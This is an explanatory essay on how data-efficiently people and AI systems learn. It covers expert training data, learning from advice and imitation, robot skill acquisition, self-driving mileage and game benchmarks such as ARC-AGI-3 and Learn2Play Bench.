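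The advertisements and revenue show that AI companies buy a lot of expert data, but not how much they need. A company competing with rivals will keep hiring experts as long as the extra examples help at all. The number per skill also depends on whether formatting a document counts as a skill or as a small part of office work. A better test would be to train copies of one model on data from 10, 100 and 1,000 experts and compare them on new tasks.

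There is some evidence that a small amount of human data can improve a model a lot. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to teach its GPT-3 model to follow instructions on many subjects. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. But the contractors weren't specialists, and following instructions acceptably is much easier than meeting a profession's standards. Patel's figure is more plausible for expert work than for a first usable version of a skill.

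### The cost of a lesson per use

A company can afford the inefficient training that Patel describes because it can spread the cost over many uses. Suppose 300 experts each work 200 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $6 million, and the computation for training costs another $4 million. If people use the skill a billion times, the $10 million comes to one cent per use.

Now suppose that training a person costs $50,000 and that the person then does the job 1,000 times a year for 20 years. Their training would cost $2.50 per use. The model's training would cost less per use than the person's once people had used the model's skill more than four million times. These figures leave out the person's wages and the cost of running the model.

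The advantage grows when the company builds its next model, because it can reuse the experts' work and pay only for the computation. A firm that hires another person has to pay for the whole training again.

Training costs more per use when people rarely need the skill. If they needed it only 10,000 times, the same training would cost $1,000 per use. A company has little reason to pay hundreds of experts to teach a model how to value antique violins, so the model would have to learn most of that skill from pretraining or from related skills. How soon AI acquires a skill may therefore depend on how many people want it as well as on how hard it is.

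### Learning games with and without advice

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) measured how much a learner gains from another player's advice. They used ten video games made of coloured squares, whose rules players had to work out. They assigned 120 people to three groups of 40, and each person played five games, with 15 lives to complete the four levels of each game. One group learned from experience alone. The other two also received written advice, one from a person who had played earlier and the other from a computer model that had.

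The model keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and updates their probabilities using

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a set of rules, E is the model's experience and L is the advice. P(T) is higher for simpler rules. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed those rules would write that advice.

Suppose the model initially assigns a 10% probability to yellow squares being deadly. It then reads a player's message, "avoid yellow". A player would be 20 times as likely to write this if yellow squares were deadly as if they were safe. The message therefore raises the odds that they are deadly from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%, without the model having to lose a life.

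With human advice, the median number of attempts fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. In four games, people and models that had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67% less often. The model needed fewer attempts than people, but Colas and colleagues had given it the set of possible rule types they built the games from, so this doesn't show that it learns better.

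Advice did little to help people in games that required quick reactions and precise movements, and it could also do harm. About 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a model that had read a false warning about harmless green squares avoided the squares for their first three attempts.

Colas and colleagues also tested whether knowledge would build up over generations, though only with models. In each of ten generations, a model played a game for two lives and then wrote advice for the next model. Later generations did better than the first in all eight games that the first hadn't mastered, although in two of them performance sometimes declined along the way. In one of these two, players could survive in two ways, and advice that described one could keep later players from trying the other.

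The chain shows on a small scale how an individual's learning time can understate the experience behind a skill. The tenth player had only two lives of its own, but it could draw on experience from 20 in total.

### Following an expert

Learners can also copy what someone does. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated landscape to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. An agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. With five spheres, it had a one in twelve chance of guessing a correct order. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order appeared in only some parts of an episode.

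To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, the researchers calculated

½(F − S)/E + ½(H − S)/E

E is the expert's score. F is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, H is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and S is its score with no expert. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves has F = E, H = E/2 and S = 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route has H = E instead, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

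In a simple version with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75 during training as the agent learned to follow the expert, and then approached 1 as it learned to remember the route. It later fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by experimenting on its own, and then ran the route more efficiently than the expert, which always passed through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

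Agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing. Imitating an expert gave the other agents enough success to learn from, much as human games did for AlphaStar. Imitation is less necessary in Go, because one side wins even when both play at random.

The trained agents learned new routes with their weights fixed. But when the expert showed them a wrong route, they copied it and kept following it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that training with unreliable experts might teach an agent whom to copy. They tested the agents with only one human demonstrator, a member of their own team.

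### Transmission and innovation

Some researchers think language models mainly pass on what people already know. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare them to writing, print and libraries. To test this view, they gave people and models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with a compass; a round-bottomed teapot, which would work; and an irrelevant object such as a stove. In a separate task, they asked which object went best with the compass.

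| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The models did better at association than at finding a substitute. However, GPT-4 scored only about 1.7 standard errors below the children, a gap that could be due to chance. Scores rose from 9% with text-davinci-003 to 76% with GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later, so there was little reason to expect a lasting limit. Choosing from three objects is also a modest kind of innovation, and the training text may well include advice on tracing round household objects.

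The researchers also used an invented machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Four-year-olds figured out how it worked by trying different blocks. Language models given descriptions of the children's trials couldn't infer the rule. Some models even mentioned the researchers' published articles about the machine.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know. They argue that making these models larger won't turn them into agents that find things out for themselves. Farrell and Shalizi restated this view in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) and added that such models tend to do worse with anything genuinely new.

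The mathematics of 2026 is evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat their training text. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction, which the system can't have copied. As a smaller example, people used general-purpose models to solve historical ciphers whose solutions nobody had published.

But part of the argument still holds. Yiu and colleagues distinguish between passing on what people have written and finding out what is true by testing ideas against the world. They put reinforcement learning closer to the second, although the systems they tried did poorly. A model that trains with a verifier can discard ideas that fail, even if people have often written them down. In mathematics, a proof checker can test an idea, and a proposed solution to a cipher can be tested by whether the decoded letter makes sense. By contrast, the models that Epoch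 AI tried on its own research tended to reuse existing ideas. These few cases suggest that models innovate first where they can check their ideas easily.

### What people have learned from machines

Culture can also pass from machines to people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. If the program's preferred move gives a 52% chance and the player's move gives 49%, the player has lost three percentage points.

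Professional Go players' moves became significantly better after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves, and these were more often good. The timing suggests that players learned from Go programs, which immediately show how a new move changes a player's chances of winning. But nearly every professional got access to such programs at about the same time, so there was no similar group without access to compare them with.

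In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas directly to four chess grandmasters. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept the concepts that another network could learn and that were missing from human games. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and finally tried new ones. All four improved, but with so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could be due to chance or practice at this kind of puzzle.

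AlphaZero cannot express its concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples. The model in the video game experiment could write advice, which helped people at least as much as advice from other people did. In both cases, people could benefit from a machine's discoveries without repeating its training.

### Documented and tacit skills

AI systems that learn from other people's knowledge should acquire thoroughly recorded skills early. Programming is the clearest example, because the finished work is text and programmers have published an enormous amount of it, along with explanations and corrections. Tax rules, contract drafting and textbook medicine are also well documented, and many people need them, so companies can afford to pay experts for examples.

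Languages show the effect of documentation most directly. Children learn to speak a language with almost no written literature about as easily as they learn English, but language models are generally much worse at such a language than at English, largely because they have less text to learn from.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Such knowledge matters even in fields that publish a lot. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

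Other knowledge would be easy to write down, but nobody has. For example, employees remember why a project uses an odd piece of code or which approaches have already failed. Such unwritten knowledge may partly explain why METR's contractors took so much longer than the maintainers to fix the same software. A company can capture some of it by recording its employees' work, so AI systems may learn a skill that depends on it sooner than expected if the skill is valuable enough.

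How long people take to learn a skill is a poor guide to how well it is documented. A tax adviser may study for years, but largely from books and worked cases that a model can also read. A new waiter may need only a few weeks to learn when diners want to be left alone, but learns it mostly by watching colleagues and making mistakes, and hardly anyone writes those lessons down.

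## Learning physical skills by practice

Physical skills are the extreme case of skills that nobody writes down. People can't explain how they keep their balance or how hard they grip an egg, so reading helps very little and the learner has to practise.

### How much practice walking takes

The infants in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, though they were on the move only 32.3% of the time, according to Jarrett (2012) in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* At that rate, six hours of such play, or about half a toddler's waking day, would include about two hours of movement.

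To estimate the total, we also need to decide when walking becomes fluent. According to *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, infants spend the first three to six months after they start walking alone learning to control their posture, and then refine their gait for several years. If we count the end of the first period as fluent, the total is

90 to 180 days × 14,000 steps ≈ 1.3 to 2.5 million steps

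Over the same period, an infant would fall 9,000 to 18,000 times and spend 170 to 350 hours moving. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, which would total 0.8 to 1.6 million steps. These estimates probably overstate the steps and understate the falls, because beginners take fewer steps and fall more often than practised walkers.

Infants also have a lot to build on when they learn to walk. *Extended Skill Learning* describes how newborns held upright often make stepping movements. These movements disappear at about two months and usually return only when the child begins to walk. The psychologist Esther Thelen found that infants who had stopped stepping did it again when she held them in water, where their legs weighed less. They had apparently kept the pattern, but their legs had grown too heavy for them to lift. Vision helps too, because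 the movement of the scene past a child shows which way they are going. Infants have also kicked, sat and usually crawled for months before their first step, but nobody knows how much of that experience is needed for walking.

Some of what infants learn by crawling doesn't carry over to walking. Karen Adolph found in 1997 that experienced crawlers slid safely down steep slopes, but after they began to walk, they stood up and walked over the edge about half the time.

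Infants practise walking in short, winding trips with many stops. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this variety is useful by training simulated football-playing robots. One team practised on paths that 15 infants had taken during play, and others practised on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat each of the others over 1,000 matches. Football involves constant turning and stopping, so the result may not apply to a robot that only has to cross a warehouse.

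### What slows a robot down

A few hundred hours of practice is very little for reinforcement learning. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2. A thousand real robots working day and night would need 45 years to get that much practice.

Robots would also break during practice, since a fall that only makes a toddler cry can wreck a robot's gearbox. And after a robot spills coffee, someone has to clean up before it can try again. Simulation avoids both problems, but simulators are least accurate when modeling contact between objects. For example, a small error in the friction between a finger and a towel can determine whether the simulated towel slips.

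Physical tasks are also harder to score than games. No fixed rule determines whether a shirt is folded well enough, so engineers have to build a detector for each task or ask a person to judge. Robots also have little to imitate. As Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out, they have no record of physical behaviour on the scale of the internet. Cooking videos, for example, show where a cook's hands go but not how hard they press.

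### Practising in simulation

One way round these obstacles is to practise in a simulator that is wrong in many ways. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand this way. An ordinary program chose which faces of the cube to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. The network earned reward for bringing the cube closer to the required position, plus 5 points for each completed move, and lost 20 points for dropping it.

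OpenAI couldn't measure every property of the real cube and hand, so it varied friction, gravity, size, delays and many other quantities in simulation. Training began in a single simulated world. The software widened the range of a quantity when the network did well at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the network did badly there. The network had a memory, which let it adjust to the cube during an attempt. The idea is that a network that works in thousands of inaccurate simulations may also work in the real world, as if it were another variation.

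The network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. OpenAI then gave the real hand ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, using a cube with built-in sensors. The hand completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

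The score is low partly because the task takes 43 moves, and small failure rates add up over that many moves, as they do over the steps of a long proof. To succeed 20% of the time, the hand has to get each move right about 96.3% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get each move right 99.76% of the time, which means failing about one-fifteenth as often.

The skill also depended on the equipment. An earlier OpenAI network had averaged 18.8 successful turns of a plain block in the same kind of hand. After the engineers changed the hardware and the simulator, the same network averaged 4.0.

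Another approach is to correct the simulator with real measurements. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. At 50 to 100 steps a second, a common rate for such controllers, that is 280 to 560 hours of flying. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulation and trained for another 20 million steps.

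Swift, an autonomous racing drone, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. In simulated tests with realistic conditions, a system trained with randomised physics couldn't complete a lap, even though randomisation had worked for the cube. A racing drone flies at its physical limits, so a controller trained to handle many possible drones may be too imprecise for the actual one.

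The champions had a week to practise on the track, and the researchers recorded 331 to 469 laps for each. At about six seconds a lap, that is under an hour of flying, compared with hundreds of simulated hours for Swift. But the pilots had already raced for years. They could also keep flying after a crash and in different light, which Swift hadn't learned to do. Swift reacted faster, with a delay of 40 milliseconds against about 220 for an expert pilot.

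Table tennis adds an opponent who changes tactics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It won every match against beginners and none against advanced players. The robot trained mostly in simulation, and the engineers repeatedly added ball paths from its real games to the simulation.

Humanoid robots now learn to balance and walk in much the same way. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Figure, a Californian robot maker, trained its whole-body controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomised environments at once, and moved it directly to real robots. If each environment ran at normal speed, an hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice, without any falls that could damage a real robot.

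### Practising on the real robot

Real-world practice becomes feasible if a person keeps the robot from wasting it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that works this way. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure to train a detector that recognises when the task is complete. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times by steering the robot.

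After that the robot practises, and is rewarded only when the detector registers success. If the robot gets stuck, the operator briefly takes over with a three-dimensional mouse. Each training update draws half its data from the robot's general practice and half from the demonstrations and corrections, so good examples don't get lost among the failures. The operator steps in less often as the robot improves.

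HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all its tasks. A system that only imitated people, using a similar amount of human data, averaged 49.7% and took almost twice as long per attempt.

| Task | Hours of practice | Success rate of imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% |
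| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% |
| Threading a timing belt over pulleys | 6 | 2% |

Luo and colleagues trained a dozen skills separately, which took about 24 hours of practice in total. A factory might accept these learning times from a new employee, but the robot was learning something much narrower. In several tasks it started with the part already in its gripper, and each skill had its own network. Someone who has learned to insert a memory card can do it on another computer without a further hour and a half of training.

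Researchers have since used human corrections to fine-tune large robot models that start with broader experience. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews this work and criticizes the methods for still learning each task as a whole and not explicitly handling changes in what the robot sees.

### Learning from demonstrations by people and robots

Developers pretrain a large robot model on many tasks, as they pretrain a language model on many kinds of text, so that it needs less practice to learn each new skill. The model takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and produces movements. Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely.

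Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) tests this approach on tasks that people find easy. The company, which builds such models, took the tasks from Benjie Holson's list of bronze, silver and gold challenges in five categories. To fine-tune its π0.6 model, it collected under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots completed the gold task in three categories (going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan) and the silver task in the other two (turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag).

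The average success rate was 52%. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision and language model with no pretraining on robots, and that model failed at every task, so general knowledge from text and pictures was not enough, at least with this much task data. The remaining gold tasks were physically impossible for the robot, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

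Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) compares a newer model with human operators at folding laundry with the same pair of heavy industrial arms. The comparison is unusually fair because the model's training included no folding on those arms, and the operators were trying them for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours' practice at teleoperation and had folded laundry with a smaller robot. The model matched their success rate, which was about 80% according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

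The same model could only partly complete an unfamiliar task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, until someone talked it through the steps. The company searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another robot. With a training set this large, it is hard to establish that any task is completely new.

Figure has tested its robots in homes they had never entered. It pretrained its Helix 2.5 model on Index, a collection of videos of everyday human activity, and then fine-tuned it to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, using data from other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how the tests were scored. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, taking no more than a minute per toy, or fold a towel so that its corners were within an inch of one another. An attempt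 failed if the robot did not complete the task or if a person intervened for safety.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) across 30 homes, according to Alexander Levi (Леви) in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An identical network without the pretraining succeeded about 9% of the time. As with the cube, individual movements can be fairly reliable even when the overall score is middling. A robot that puts away each toy successfully 96% of the time will clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time.

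Commercial use is still limited. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. Figure's rival 1X sells a home robot called NEO, whose owners can arrange for a remote expert to supervise difficult jobs. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that humanoids were still far from general-purpose and that researchers cited problems with data and reliability.

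### Twenty hours of driving lessons

Driving is the most common example of how quickly people learn a physical skill. Dwarkesh Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience. At 16 waking hours a day, those years come to about 93,000 hours, so his ratio implies at least 93 million to 930 million hours for the cars. The low end is about 4.7 million times the 20 hours of practice.

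The miles that companies report give a rough check on Patel's range. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At 25 miles an hour, that is 4 million hours, or about 43 times the teenager's 93,000. Tesla's count for its supervised driving software was about 6 billion miles by October 2025. At 30 miles an hour, that is 200 million hours, or about 2,100 times the teenager's total. Neither figure measures training data, since companies train on selected moments and also use simulation. The range is plausible for Tesla, but for Waymo it depends heavily on how we count simulated driving.

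Companies also use much of the mileage to show that a car is safe. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, its chance of causing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles without a death that e^(−rn) = 0.05, which is about 3/r miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this in 2016 to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A car that learned as fast as a teenager would still need that record. Teenagers can drive without one, even though new teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced adults.

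The comparison also treats a fleet as one learner. An improvement from one car's experience can reach every other car in a software update, but each teenager has to learn from the beginning. If four million Americans learn to drive each year with 20 hours of practice each, they practice for 80 million hours in total, close to the low end of Patel's range for the cars. If a million self-driving cars shared 93 million hours of data, that would be 93 hours per car. Sample efficiency still matters when a car meets a rare hazard for the first time, because a teenager may understand at once that a ladder is about to fall off the truck ahead.

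### Missing data or a hard problem

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. It argues that people can't program skills they don't consciously understand, and that the web doesn't record those skills. Figure's *Introducing Index* likewise calls generalisation a data problem. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, but their experiments support it. Pretraining on physical behaviour raised success from about 9% to 56% in Figure's comparison and from 0% to 52% in Physical Intelligence's.

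Patel instead concludes that the main problem is how inefficiently AI systems learn. He says that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations haven't taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with the same machines. If a person can do the dishes by controlling a robot, the robot's body isn't what prevents it from doing them on its own.

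The two explanations are compatible. Robots learn less efficiently than people, and they don't yet have the enormous surplus of data that compensates for this in language models. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, so two million hours of demonstrations is only about 20 times a person's physical experience. Language models train on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person receives. If robots needed the same surplus, they would need about 5 billion hours. Levi says Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 18 million hours a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 300 years to reach 5 billion.

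Nobody knows whether robots need a surplus that large. Hours of video aren't equivalent to hours of practice, because video leaves out force and touch. Better learning methods could reduce how much data robots need, as HIL-SERL did for narrow tasks, and so could more suitable data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says pretrained models already need substantially less data for each new task, though it describes deploying robots as challenging.

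Some of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Cloth can take far more shapes than a drone, and a home contains objects that no engineer has measured. Evolution and years of handling things have prepared people for both. An expert drone pilot needs years of practice, but Swift beat three champions after training with an accurate simulator and 50 seconds of real flight data. Many ten-year-olds can tidy a room, fold towels and make a bed in a house they have never visited, but Figure's robot failed in 44% of its attempts.

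## Learning an unfamiliar task during use

To compare how people and AI systems learn something new, researchers use games that neither has played. In a more familiar task, the result mostly reflects earlier practice, as when a ten-year-old who has tidied rooms for years tidies an unfamiliar house. With a new game, researchers can count every action from the start, and plotting performance over the first few attempts shows how quickly each player works out the rules. A final score doesn't show this, because one player may reach it in ten attempts and another in ten thousand.

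In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much each task differs from what it has encountered before. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill at one task almost without limit by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. On this definition, a program that needs 44 million games to master chess is less intelligent than a person who needs a few thousand, if both start with the same knowledge.

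### Ninety small games

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) plots learning curves for 300 people on 90 simple video games. In one game, Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. The researchers compared people with two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN and Rainbow, and with their own program, EMPA.

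EMPA updates the probabilities of possible descriptions of a game's rules as it plays, like the model that read players' advice in the experiment by Colas and colleagues. It plans its moves by simulating the game under the most probable description. If it hasn't yet seen two kinds of object touch, it plans a route that will bring them together.

The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / actions taken)

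In Bait, the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 actions. A player who took exactly 1,000 would score 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN needed 250,000 actions to win two levels and never won a third. Even if we ignore its later failed attempts, its score is 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22, and Rainbow did no better on average. Much of this gap comes from what each learner starts with. People usually finish within 1,000 actions, a point at which the deep learning algorithms are still moving at random. EMPA received a list of objects instead of an image and only considered descriptions written in the language that defines the games. So in 2021 a machine could learn a new game about as fast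 as a person, but only if researchers wrote the necessary prior knowledge by hand.

Language models get much of that knowledge from pretraining. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on twelve games of the same family, which 32 people had played in a brain scanner. The models' weights stayed fixed. The models received the colours and positions of the objects as text, some general hints about such games, and a record of everything they had seen and written so far. They needed about as many actions as people did to win a level for the first time, whereas two deep reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more.

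That comparison leaves out levels that a player never won, because they have no such number. People won 75% of their levels, while the models won between 11% and 65%. DeepSeek V4-Flash's timing was the least like people's, yet it won the second-largest share of levels. The models also gained less from winning. When they won the same level again, they took a median of 45 to 88 actions, compared with 32 for people. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one, though larger models did this less.

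### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a larger test of this kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The only instruction is to win, so the player has to work out what counts as winning. Nothing moves while the player thinks. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity.

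Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic kind of move, and later levels combine what the player has already discovered. A player who wins an early level by luck will therefore usually get stuck soon afterwards.

For the human baseline, the foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each game. Each person had one attempt at a game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

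The test scores action efficiency, which is how few interactions with an unfamiliar environment a learner needs to solve it. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median, h. If a model completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

min((h/a)², 1.15)

Squaring the ratio of human to model actions penalizes inefficiency heavily. Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, a model that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one shortcut from dominating the result. The baseline was originally the second-best player and the cap was 1, but the foundation changed both in April 2026, partly because one lucky run could set the baseline.

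A game's score is an average in which each level's weight is its number. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Median person's actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The model scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 49%. Without the fifth level, it couldn't have scored more than 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average over all the games. To limit costs, the foundation also stops a model that has taken five times the median number of actions on a level.

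### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the best of the four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Part of the problem was the software around the model. When researchers at Duke University let Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its own moves, its score rose from 0 to 97% on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

Six months later the result had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. It kept track of objects, rules and planned moves in an algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game.

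ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has figured out how a game works. It had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they finished a game. The more common problem is that the model never figures out how the game works.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, though on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

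A model could score 70% either by finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the median person, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest. It is debatable which setup is fairer. The standard one treats every company's models alike, but the one that preserves reasoning is closer to the conditions people played under, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

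### What the action count leaves out

Only a move that changes the game counts as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, but the extra reasoning costs money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they finish 42% of their attempts, that comes to about $35 per finished game, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The private games that Astra played are harder, so people's cost on those games would be somewhat higher.

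People also had little reason to limit their actions. They earned the bonus for finishing a game, however many moves it took, and pressing a key to see what happens is easier than predicting the result. The median person's action count may therefore be well above what people could achieve if they tried to minimize it.

The score doesn't include earlier training either. The private games were new to Astra, but it may have trained on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used that test's number code for colours without being given it. This suggests that the puzzles were well represented in its training data. Developers could also generate many imitations of the newer games and train on them. The foundation tried to limit the benefit of such training by making the private games work differently from the public ones.

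The games are also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can establish a rule. If results varied by chance, a player would need about 20 trials to distinguish reliably between an action that works 80% of the time and one that works half the time. Each game also has a fixed goal and shows when the player has reached it. Someone learning a new job often has neither advantage, since a customer may respond differently to the same offer on different days and nobody tells the learner when the goal has been reached.

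### Games with counterintuitive rules

A model that expects keys to open doors may do well at a new game without learning much from it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore designed the 20 text games in *Learn2Play Bench* with hidden rules that are new or go against expectation. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, without code or AI tools.

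The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of a reference score for that game, usually the best possible one. They also calculated how much each player improved from early attempts to late ones.

| Player | Best score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 23.8 |
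| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 9.2 |

OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model run commands and work with files. The table is better evidence that leading agents outpace a typical student in learning these games than that people as a whole are ahead. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students beat every agent, but they chose the best student separately for each game, after seeing the scores, while an agent's figure is the average of its best scores in three runs. If 25 equally skilled people play a game and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve, the best score will average about two standard deviations above the mean.

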